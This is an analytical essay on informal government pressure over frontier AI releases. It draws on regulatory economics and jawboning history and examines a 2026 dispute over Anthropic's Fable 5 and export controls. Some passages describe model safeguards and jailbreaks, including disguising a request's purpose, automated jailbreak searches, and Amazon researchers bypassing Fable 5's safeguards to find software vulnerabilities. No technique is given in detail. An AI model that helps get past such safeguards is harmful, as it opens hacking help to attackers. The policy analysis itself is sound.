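# Informal Regulator Pressure in AI Safety Governance

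## What informal regulatory pressure is and how it reached frontier AI

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of customers because the US government had asked it to limit the release. The group numbered around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). No law or agency order required the limit. In its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI called the limit a short-term step and wrote that "this kind of government access process" should not become the default.

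Informal regulatory pressure, or informal pressure for short, is an attempt by officials to change a company's conduct by request, warning or private negotiation. No statute, regulation, licence condition or court order obliges the company to comply, so it can legally refuse.

A company with a legal right to refuse a request may still expect to lose a contract or attract an investigation if it does. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, human rights groups and academics, warns in *Diffuse and Informal Interventions in AI Development* that governments can threaten regulation, or withhold benefits, to push AI providers into changing their models. A request backed by a threat is still informal pressure, whether or not it is lawful.

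### Borderline cases

Informal pressure is easiest to distinguish from binding regulation, because a company that refuses to comply with binding regulation breaks the law. Two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive, a letter that requires one named company to get a licence before giving foreigners access to a product. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disputed the order but had to take the models offline.

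Informal pressure is harder to identify in the European Union, where the AI Act is binding law and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models, can fine them. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes private "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as "a first tool of choice". When an official uses such a meeting to ask for something the Act already requires, that is ordinary enforcement, but asking for more than the Act requires is informal pressure. A single meeting can easily include both, and outsiders will have trouble telling them apart.

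Self-regulation involves no official. In April 2026 Anthropic shared Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, with selected partners and kept it from the public. The Information compares that release with OpenAI's in June. The two look much alike from outside, but Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government had asked for the June limit, while Anthropic presented the April one as its own decision. Mythos is a borderline case because a company may restrict a product when it expects officials to object. Without a request, the case falls outside the definition, even if the expectation had the same effect as a request.

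A negotiated settlement starts from a legal case. In August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to the High Court over the use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. X agreed to suspend the practice before the court ruled. This counts as a settlement because X gave its undertaking to a court during proceedings. It would have been informal pressure if the commission had secured the same promise in a meeting, with no case under way.

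### Older names for the practice

Regulators in other fields have long worked this way. Central bankers call it *moral suasion* when they urge commercial banks to restrain their lending without changing any rule. In American broadcasting, regulation by *raised eyebrow* meant that a member of the Federal Communications Commission would express displeasure at some kind of programme, and stations would comply because they needed the commission to renew their licences. Japanese ministries steered whole industries through *administrative guidance*, a practice so established that a 1993 statute defines it and makes compliance voluntary. Americans also call informal pressure *jawboning*, as when presidents in the 1960s pressed steelmakers and unions over prices and wages. Today the word mostly refers to official pressure on speech, above all on what online platforms publish or remove.

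### Frontier models, safeguards and jailbreaks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because the frontier moves, legislators have needed a measurable criterion, and most have chosen the amount of computation used in training. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier-AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives the main thresholds. The EU's heaviest duties begin at 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), while California's law begins at 10^26. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked about fifteen models between the two thresholds and only three above the higher one.

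Officials worry about these models largely because the same skill can be used to help or harm. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps defenders repair them and attackers break in. Mythos reportedly found thousands of flaws across the major operating systems on its own, and SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that such a model can also work out how to exploit them, which cuts the time an attack takes. Similarly, knowledge that speeds up vaccine research might also help someone make a pathogen. Every US state bill in the CSIS comparison covers both cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

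A safeguard is a measure that keeps a model from giving such help. OpenAI describes several layers of safeguards for GPT-5.6. It trains the model to refuse certain requests. Separate programs check the model's answers as it writes them and can pause an answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. Suspicious activity can also lead to a review of the customer's whole account. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model past its safeguards, for instance by disguising the purpose of a request. The most serious jailbreaks work across many requests, and OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time searching for them automatically.

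No amount of searching can show that a model has no jailbreaks left, so the practical question is how severe a jailbreak must be to delay a release. In mid-2026 there was no agreed answer. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that industry and government had no common view when Washington acted against Anthropic, and it quotes no rule that either side could have applied. One person familiar with the dispute thought a shared severity scale might have prevented the export controls. Without one, officials and companies have to argue over each model separately, which leaves a lot of room for private requests.

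### From the 2023 commitments to the 2026 requests

The White House obtained the first prominent set of AI safety promises on 21 July 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI each made voluntary commitments, or promises to do things that no law requires. They said they would test their systems before release, with outsiders taking part, and share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect their model weights (the trained parameters needed to copy a model), help users recognise AI-generated content, and report publicly on what their systems could and could not do.

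Some of this required little new work from the companies. As the law firm Slaughter and May pointed out, they already tested their models before release, and the text didn't specify what the testing would involve or who would do it. The companies also needed little persuading in 2023, when OpenAI was itself calling for the government to license powerful models. The White House acknowledged that new laws would have to follow. Part of the arrangement became binding that October, when President Biden used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to require companies to share safety test results with the government.

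Britain relied on agreement from the start. Rishi Sunak's government set up the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) around the time of its AI summit in November 2023, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their most advanced models before launch. The institute had no statutory right to this access. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which each promised to publish a framework for identifying severe risks and deciding when they had become intolerable. CSIS counts 20 signatories and thinks the light terms probably resulted from negotiation with the companies in the weeks before the summit. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a testing centre inside the Commerce Department, signed its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

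In January 2025, on the first day of his new term, President Trump revoked the Biden order and with it the reporting requirement, and his administration began removing what it saw as obstacles to innovation. That summer the testing centre became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Britain had already renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented CAISI as a place where companies could have a model checked, and ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him as adding, "we're not going to regulate it". But SSTI, an organisation that follows innovation policy, noted at the time that the centre kept the job of making voluntary agreements with developers, so the administration could still make requests of them.

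It began to use that channel in earnest after Mythos. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said in the spring of 2026 that the White House was considering an order requiring models with major security implications to be proven safe before release. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials spoke publicly of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. In May CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the developers whose models it could test before release. Meanwhile, administration officials argued among themselves for weeks about how strict the new system should be and whether companies would have to take part.

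The side that wanted a voluntary system won, at least formally. The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 directs officials to design a classified test of hacking ability and use it to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". The government may then ask a covered model's developer for early access to it for up to 30 days. A clause quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* rules out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

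Officials had until August to build this framework, but the next models arrived in June. The directive to Anthropic came on June 12. Less than two weeks later, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The earlier commitments had dealt with general practices such as testing and disclosure, while this request concerned access to one product and came from offices with no power to license software.

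The centre that does the testing is small for its current role. In the summer of 2026 CAISI had an operating budget of $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that it would need $84 million a year to carry out the administration's AI plan. The centre has since changed its name again, to CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government. Its independence is in some doubt. In November the Associated Press reported, in a story carried as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

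### What binding law covers

Most binding law on frontier AI is new. The EU AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has had the power to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, the office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases it can seek to have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. For models on sale before August 2025, developers generally have until August 2027 to comply. The EU postponed other parts of the Act this year but left these rules unchanged.

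In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Both laws place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The penalties are small for companies of that size. California's are capped at $1 million per violation, and New York's at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that requires independent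 audits of developers' safety practices, the only such requirement in the United States (Dunne, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, 2026).

None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. The American ones mainly require companies to write and publish their own safety practices and to report when something goes wrong. California's governor vetoed an earlier, stronger bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, and legislators removed compulsory outside evaluation from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act before they passed. The state laws don't settle whether a particular model needs another month of testing or a shorter list of first customers, so an American official who thinks it does has good reason to contact the developer directly. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described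 a draft under negotiation in September that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, but Congress has not enacted it.

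## Why a company agrees to a request it could refuse

A company that receives an informal request has to guess what officials will do if it refuses. It can treat the request as advice if it expects nothing to happen, but its legal right to refuse is much less useful if it expects an export ban.

### How the bargaining goes

A request starts with something an official has learned, perhaps from a government test, the developer or another company. The official usually knows less about the product than the developer does. Héritier and Eckert (2008) observe in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* that political actors increasingly rely on private actors for expertise in technically complex areas. The developer knows less than the official about what the government is prepared to do.

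The official then asks for a specific change. In September 2026, for example, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models.

The official may name a consequence, hint at one or leave it out. Álvarez Ugarte (2026), in *Ruling by bullying*, a study of how governments steer internet companies, counts all three as threats of regulation if the official has power over the company, because that power stands behind whatever the official says. (American courts draw a line between persuasion and unlawful coercion, which is a separate question from why companies comply.)

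Next, the company estimates how likely the consequence is, which depends largely on who is asking. A single senator has little direct authority over a large online retailer, while an antitrust authority's board member who can propose a rule has a good deal. The likelihood also depends on what officials have already done. Álvarez Ugarte argues that hearings, requests for information and draft policy papers suggest a stronger commitment to regulate, so companies take the same words more seriously after such steps.

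Finally, the company can agree, refuse or offer something smaller, such as a two-week delay when the official wanted a month. A smaller offer often has a chance of being accepted, because formal action uses up staff time and political support, and officials may prefer a modest concession now to a dispute they could lose.

### What officials can use or withhold

A threat needs a formal backstop, meaning a legal power or public benefit that officials could use or withhold after a refusal. Five kinds are available against an AI developer in the United States:

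- Export controls: in June 2026 senior officials spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw a model voluntarily, as Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, reported, and then imposed controls that forced it to.
- Procurement: the government can stop buying from a company. The Food and Drug Administration has sometimes sent a drug maker a warning letter and advised government buyers to avoid the firm until it fixed the problem. The federal government is the country's largest buyer of prescription drugs, so recipients could often do little but comply, according to Brito (2014), in *“Agency Threats” and the Rule of Law*.
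- Emergency production powers: Republicans and the industry thought President Biden's use of the Defense Production Act an overreach at the time, and President Trump has not invoked the act against AI companies, Axios reports.
- Investigations: an agency can open one without having proved anything, and the company has to pay lawyers and explain itself to investors while it lasts.
- New legislation: Congress can write a rule stricter than the request. This threat has been fairly weak, since years of bipartisan effort have produced no comprehensive AI safety law, but it grows when a bill is moving.

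In the European Union, the AI Office can already impose fines and restrictions, so a developer there has to consider enforcement of an existing law as well as the chance of a new one.

Officials can also offer benefits, most obviously a government contract. Another is early clarity about what the government will object to, which companies badly wanted in the summer of 2026. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) found that some in the industry had bet on Trump's hands-off approach and were now yearning for Biden-style regulation. A few days later, Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, reported that the government was negotiating release standards with developers. A company in those talks learns early what officials want and has some chance of changing it.

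Officials can also protect a careful company from losing customers to less careful rivals by asking every leading developer to take the same precaution.

John Braithwaite, an Australian scholar of regulation, is generally sceptical of rewards and considers punishment more useful in regulation. *Rewards and Regulation* (Braithwaite, 2002) argues that companies respond well to rewards in competitive markets, where they cannot manipulate any single buyer, but tend to manipulate a regulator that offers rewards.

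### The compliance condition

The company's choice can be written with three quantities. Let *c* be the cost of complying, *p* the chance that officials take formal action if the company refuses, and *L* the loss that this action would cause. Refusal costs the company *p × L* on average, so it agrees when

*c ≤ p × L*

The chance *p* is the company's own estimate, so a bluff works as well as a real threat as long as the company believes it. *L* includes lost sales, legal fees and damage to the company's standing with customers, investors and officials it will deal with again. A benefit the company gets only if it agrees, such as a contract, reduces *c*.

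This simple version assumes that the company cares only about money and judges a small chance of a large loss by its expected value. A company that fears ruin will agree more readily. The condition also assumes that agreeing removes the risk. If officials might take the same action anyway, agreeing only reduces the risk, and the company will give up less in return.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Officials ask a developer to limit a new model to a few customers for one month, which would cost it $40 million in sales. If it refuses and they impose export controls, it would lose $500 million. Officials have never done this to an AI company, so the developer puts the chance that they would at 5%. Its expected loss from refusing is therefore $25 million, which is less than the $40 million it would lose by agreeing, so it refuses.

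A few weeks later, a rival refuses a similar request, and officials impose export controls on its model. Our developer now estimates the chance at 20%, which raises its expected loss to $100 million. When officials repeat their request, it agrees. It would have agreed at any estimate of 8% or more.

The request, the model and the evidence about its dangers are the same as before. The only new fact is that another company has been punished. Officials could now ask for a longer delay, since the developer would accept up to two and a half months at the same monthly cost.

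Internet regulation offers an older example. In 2004 Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, gave a speech urging internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", none of which was law. The commission then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that was allegedly blocking internet calls. In less than a month, the company signed a settlement and made a "voluntary" payment of $15,000, without admitting wrongdoing. In Brito's view, the rest of the industry took the settlement as a warning. Axios describes a similar effect in 2026, saying that AI companies need to keep the government happy after the recent action against Anthropic.

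### Economic models of the bargain

Economists developed this reasoning for pollution. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a regulator that offers a polluter an agreement, while a legislature may impose a law if the two fail to agree. Segerson and Miceli published a journal version in 1998 as *Voluntary Environmental Agreements: Good or Bad News for Environmental Protection?*

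In one economic model of pollution control, a company agrees largely because of the threat of legislation. With a single company, some agreement always leaves both sides better off than a fight over legislation. The company generally cuts pollution more when the law is more likely. If the law is likely enough, the agreement can produce the cut that is best for society, although the model does not guarantee it.

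In Fleckinger and Glachant's (2010) model, from *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, a company that has not already acted on its own accepts any agreement that costs no more than the probability of legislation times the cost of obeying the law. This is the condition above, with *L* as the cost of obeying the law. If costs rise with the square of the cut in pollution, for example, a one-in-four chance of legislation will get the company to agree to at most half the cut that the law would demand. The regulator may still accept, because the agreement makes that smaller cut certain and saves the effort of getting a law passed.

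Relative to what it is asked to do, an AI developer can have more to lose by refusing than a company in the pollution models. In those models, a company that refuses an agreement faces a law that demands more of the same thing. But an official who asks an AI developer for a one-month delay may have the power to take the whole product offline. The developer could then lose many times what the delay would cost, so a small chance that the official will use that power is enough to secure agreement.

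Fleckinger and Glachant also consider a company that cuts some pollution before anyone asks. The regulator then has less to gain from a law and puts less effort into getting one. Legislation becomes less likely, which lowers the most the company will concede in a later negotiation. In their model, early self-restraint leaves society worse off when a voluntary agreement follows, but better off when the regulator can only legislate. They note that an earlier model by Lyon and Maxwell, which puts legislation before the agreement and adds a subsidy, gives the opposite result. An AI developer that publishes its own safety rules may therefore be protecting the public, weakening the case for a stricter rule, or both.

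### The safety benefit is missing from the condition

The condition depends on the company's costs and its fear of officials, but not on how much good the request would do. In the example, a developer facing a 5% chance of punishment refuses the one-month delay even if it would prevent $2 billion of damage by hackers. With a 20% chance, the developer agrees even if the delay would prevent no damage. So a company's decision to agree or refuse does not show whether the request was wise.

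The benefit can affect the outcome indirectly, because officials who see a great danger may try harder to act on it, and companies may notice. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the regulator works harder for a law that would do more good, which raises *p*. However, they assume that the regulator wants what is best for society and can tell what that is. In practice, an official who misreads a test result can frighten a company as much as one who reads it correctly. Hansen (1997), in *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*, examined several models of how governments reach voluntary agreements and could not rule out agreements that raise companies' costs and leave society worse off.

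### Threats against a whole industry

A company may be less willing to cooperate when officials threaten many companies at once. If a law becomes less likely once enough of them cooperate, each company would prefer to let the others do it. Segerson and Miceli found that this free-riding can make an agreement less likely.

Free riding need not prevent a voluntary agreement. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) studies an industry that faces an emissions tax if it misses a target. The published version reports that some companies will still take part, because they are better off meeting the target for everyone than paying the tax. The industry as a whole also prefers this to the tax, even though a few companies do all the work and the total cost is higher than necessary. The most reluctant company can also stall negotiations. *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental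 Agreements* (Manzini, 2000) describes a "toughest firm principle", under which the company most hostile to controls essentially determines what everyone agrees to.

Free-riding may help explain why the White House got only general promises in 2023 but a limit on a particular product in 2026. The seven companies of 2023 faced a possible law covering all of them, so each could hope the others' good behaviour would prevent it. A developer facing export controls on its own model can't count on a rival's good behaviour to prevent them.

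### The shadow of hierarchy and the enforcement pyramid

Political scientists say that private parties negotiate in the *shadow of hierarchy* when the government might intervene. Hierarchy here means the state's power to command. The concept is broader than the threat economists describe, because it covers anything the state might do, not just one particular law. Héritier and Eckert studied voluntary environmental agreements in Europe to learn whether industries need this shadow to make such agreements and make them work.

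A stronger threat of intervention does not always help an industry regulate itself. *Political contestation in the shadow of hierarchy* (Meyer, 2012) offers an example from freight transport that runs against what it describes as a widespread belief that industries regulate themselves well only under a credible threat. When companies were setting technical standards for moving goods between different kinds of transport, the prospect of intervention could draw political disputes into their work and make agreement harder. The same could happen to a technical question such as how to rate the severity of a jailbreak, if companies expect the answer to decide who faces export controls.

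*The Benign Big Gun*, a chapter of Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), discusses how a regulator should use the threat of sanctions. It arranges the regulator's options in an *enforcement pyramid*. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) summarises the levels as persuasion at the broad base, then warning letters and civil penalties, with criminal penalties and the loss of a licence at the narrow top. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up only when a company refuses to cooperate, and comes back down when it reforms. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that regulators can be gentlest when they have a large sanction in reserve and many smaller ones below it.

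In June 2026, American federal officials could telephone an AI developer or cut off its foreign users with an export order, but they had no frontier-AI statute under which to send a formal warning or impose a modest fine. With so few steps in between, a dispute can go from a phone call to an export order within a day. Until officials have used such a drastic power over a minor matter, a developer may also doubt that they would.

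The pyramid relies on the regulator and the company dealing with each other repeatedly. Ayres and Braithwaite draw on the political scientist John Scholz, who analysed regulation as a game in which each side does best by cooperating until the other cheats, then retaliating, and then forgiving. They concede that persuasion fails in a single encounter with a company interested only in profit. Frontier developers release models often and meet the same officials each time, so if a developer refuses a request about one model, the officials could treat its next model worse.

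There are reasons for caution about the scheme. *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* (Mascini, 2013) suggests that practitioners liked the pyramid partly because it endorsed the professional freedom they already wanted, and that scholars came to neglect the moral questions in the original book. Braithwaite himself warns in *Responsive regulation* that a game between the state and business will end in capture unless a third party takes part.

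### Companies that want the request

Some companies agree even when they expect no punishment. Ayres and Braithwaite, who base much of their argument on interviews and observation in several industries, found managers who were moved by profit at some times and by responsibility at others. Nursing homes in places where inspectors never prosecuted still often agreed to costly improvements. Some managers said they agreed because it was the law, and others because they shared the inspector's view of what was best for residents.

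Only the second explanation applies to an informal request, since no law requires compliance. A developer that shares the official's worry about a model wants some of what the official asks for. It loses less from the delay than an indifferent company would, and may lose nothing on balance, in which case it will agree even if *p* is zero. Threatening such a company can backfire. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that people who see themselves as responsible resent being treated as if only punishment could move them, and become less willing to regulate themselves.

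Even a cooperative company's willingness to comply may depend on how officials treat uncooperative ones. Chester Bowles, who helped run American price controls during the Second World War, concluded that 20% of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably obey too, but only if the government could credibly threaten the 5%. These percentages are one administrator's impressions of wartime price rules, so they can't be applied to a handful of AI developers.

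A company may also welcome a request. In the invented example, suppose $30 million of the $40 million cost would come from losing customers to rivals during the delay. If officials make the same request of those rivals, and the rivals agree, the cost falls to $10 million, and the developer will accept even if the chance of punishment is only 5%. If the developer was already worried about the model, it may be glad that officials asked, since it could not have afforded to wait alone. A request also gives managers an explanation for investors who wanted an earlier release.

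Outsiders will have trouble telling whether a company agreed because it was convinced or because it feared the consequences of refusing. Axios reported that after the government talks over GPT-5.6, Altman said on CNBC that he "thought it was a very productive process". He may well have meant it, but a company that had given in reluctantly would have good reason to say the same if it expected to need those officials' goodwill for its next model.

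### Wu and Brito on regulation by threat

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, argues in *Agency Threats* (2011) that regulators are sometimes right to use threats. He defends them in industries that are changing fast, where the facts are unclear and a formal rule might be out of date before it takes effect. He finds them much harder to justify in a mature industry.

Wu argues that without threats, an agency facing a new technology has two poor choices. It can write a binding rule based on guesses and then have to keep it for years, or it can wait while companies settle their habits and business models without any public say. A threat lets the agency influence the industry early and change its mind later. Companies may even prefer a threat to a long formal process, and a company that thinks the agency is wrong can refuse and see whether the agency follows through.

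Brito replies that this is a false choice. An agency short of facts can open an inquiry, hold workshops or send investigators, and American law allows expedited rules in an emergency. He argues that the uncertainty Wu cites also counts against threats, because an official who knows too little to write a sound rule also knows too little to make a sound threat, and mistakes in a fast-moving industry may be especially harmful. Brito adds that Wu gives no evidence that agencies can easily withdraw a mistaken threat, and that an agency may stand by one to protect its reputation.

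Brito is particularly persuasive about the freedom to refuse. Agencies would have no reason to make threats that companies could safely ignore. A recent broadcasting case that Reid (2026) examines in *Jawbreaking and Counterboning* supports him. Jimmy Kimmel's late-night show went off the air for a time after the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission threatened broadcasters. Reid considers the threats plainly unlawful but finds that the law still offers little remedy against the official. He therefore proposes legally requiring companies that carry other people's speech to refuse unlawful demands, which would make complying less attractive relative to refusing.

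Brito rests these points on an argument about the rule of law from the economist Friedrich Hayek, that people can plan only if they know in advance how the government will use its power. Powell's "Internet Freedoms" illustrate the problem. In 2010, five years after Madison River had settled, a federal appeals court held that the commission had no jurisdiction to enforce such principles against the cable company Comcast. The threat had secured something that the law did not authorise. Wu considers threats abusive if they are meant to get around limits set by Congress, and Brito points out that this seems to cover Wu's favourite example.

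Frontier AI closely fits Wu's description of a fast-changing industry. Brito's reply that agencies can issue emergency rules is weaker here, because an agency can issue one only on a subject that Congress has given it authority over, and no federal agency has general authority over the release of AI models. Brito could answer that officials without authority should ask Congress for it. His point about knowledge is harder to answer, because officials who make a request informally still need to know how severe a jailbreak must be to justify a restriction.

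*Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) proposes a middle course between the two. It shares Wu's concern about delay, since young industries consolidate and gain political power while agencies gather facts. But it would give agencies an explicit legal power to impose a temporary moratorium on a risky technology while they organise experiments to learn how dangerous it is and how to make it safer. A developer would then know who could stop a release and what the government was trying to find out. American agencies would need a new statute to do this for AI models.

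## The Fable 5 dispute, from private request to export order and back

In the spring of 2026, before the export-control directive of 12 June, US officials repeatedly pressed Anthropic over who could use its most capable models. Anthropic discussed some of their objections and immediately complied with at least one request.

### Access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it to a small group of companies through Project Glasswing, a programme that let them search their own software for flaws before hackers did. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) lists 12 launch partners, all American technology or financial firms, and about 40 American software companies that Anthropic added in consultation with US security agencies.

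Later in April the company proposed adding roughly 70 organisations, which would have more than doubled the number of users, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026). The White House told Anthropic that it opposed the plan. Its objections concerned security and computing capacity. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, and other officials believed that Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", in a statement printed in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), and described its talks with the government about new participants as collaborative.

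Some weeks later Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 organisations, many overseas, and the administration approved it. Then the company disclosed that about 50 others already had access. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* reports this, citing the Washington Post, and adds that Anthropic announced 150 additions to Glasswing on 2 June. According to Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*, which also relies on the Post, Anthropic took several days to name the extra organisations, and the administration began considering export controls during the delay.

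One of them was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. WIRED identified it as SK Telecom, the country's largest wireless carrier. The White House asked Anthropic to cut the company off, and Anthropic did so immediately. Officials did not threaten export controls at that point, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. SK Telecom denies having ties to China. It earned only about $1.9 million there in 2024 and had seven employees in the country, although other SK Group companies have extensive Chinese interests.

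Officials got what they asked for, but the affair still damaged their trust in Anthropic. The Post reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the June directive was partly due to suspected access by a China-linked group. Anthropic may therefore have faced a much higher risk of formal action than it could have guessed from a request made without a threat.

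### The launch and Amazon's report

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted Glasswing partners, who received it for defensive work.

Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company warned at launch that someone would probably find one eventually.

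Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call they had scheduled about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that he also stressed his concern about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models.

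At least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

### The calls of 12 June

Both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to act before ordering it to. They disagree about how long officials gave the company and what it answered. Almost everything known about the calls comes from unnamed people on the two sides, who had reason to make their own side look patient.

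According to Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after the deadline. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

Officials describe a longer effort. One told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the latest model. Politico reported, according to a summary by the South Korean technology outlet Digital Today, that officials waited about an hour and a quarter for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to take their call, and that three more calls followed. Bessent told Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision, according to Fortune (2026). Officials also claimed that the company had said Amodei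 was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

The two sides also differ over what officials had said before the launch. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment. But several of Fox Business' sources said the government had made clear that this release would be the first test case for the executive order of 2 June. Both accounts could be true, since officials may have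 accepted the launch and still expected the company to move quickly if someone found a problem.

Officials demanded that Anthropic either fix the jailbreak or remove the models, and the two sides disagree about whether it refused. Amodei and his colleagues argued that the jailbreak was relatively simple, that people could get the same results from other models, and that it revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. A source familiar with the government's thinking took this as a "lack of seriousness" and told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. The company's side insists it never refused to fix anything. A company can dispute the need for a withdrawal and still be willing to repair a safeguard, but an official who wants the product offline that afternoon will probably take the objection as a refusal.

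Another official gave a different reason for the order. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), the official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Repairing one jailbreak would not have achieved that, which complicates the claim that a quick fix would have prevented the order.

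### How a limit on foreigners became a general withdrawal

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American makers of semiconductors and chip-making equipment about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national worldwide. Lutnick cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience.

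Export controls normally apply when goods or technical information leave the country. Under the *deemed export* rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export. If an American company shows a controlled design to a French engineer at its office in California, the law treats this much like sending the design to France.

Lutnick's letter extended this reasoning to a service that people use over the internet. Anthropic's customers send requests to the model and get answers back, but the model stays on the company's servers. The Commerce Department nevertheless treated access by a foreign national as a transfer that required a licence. This applied to a German student in Boston as well as a user in Berlin, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)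 calls the approach novel, and lawyers dispute whether the statute allows it.

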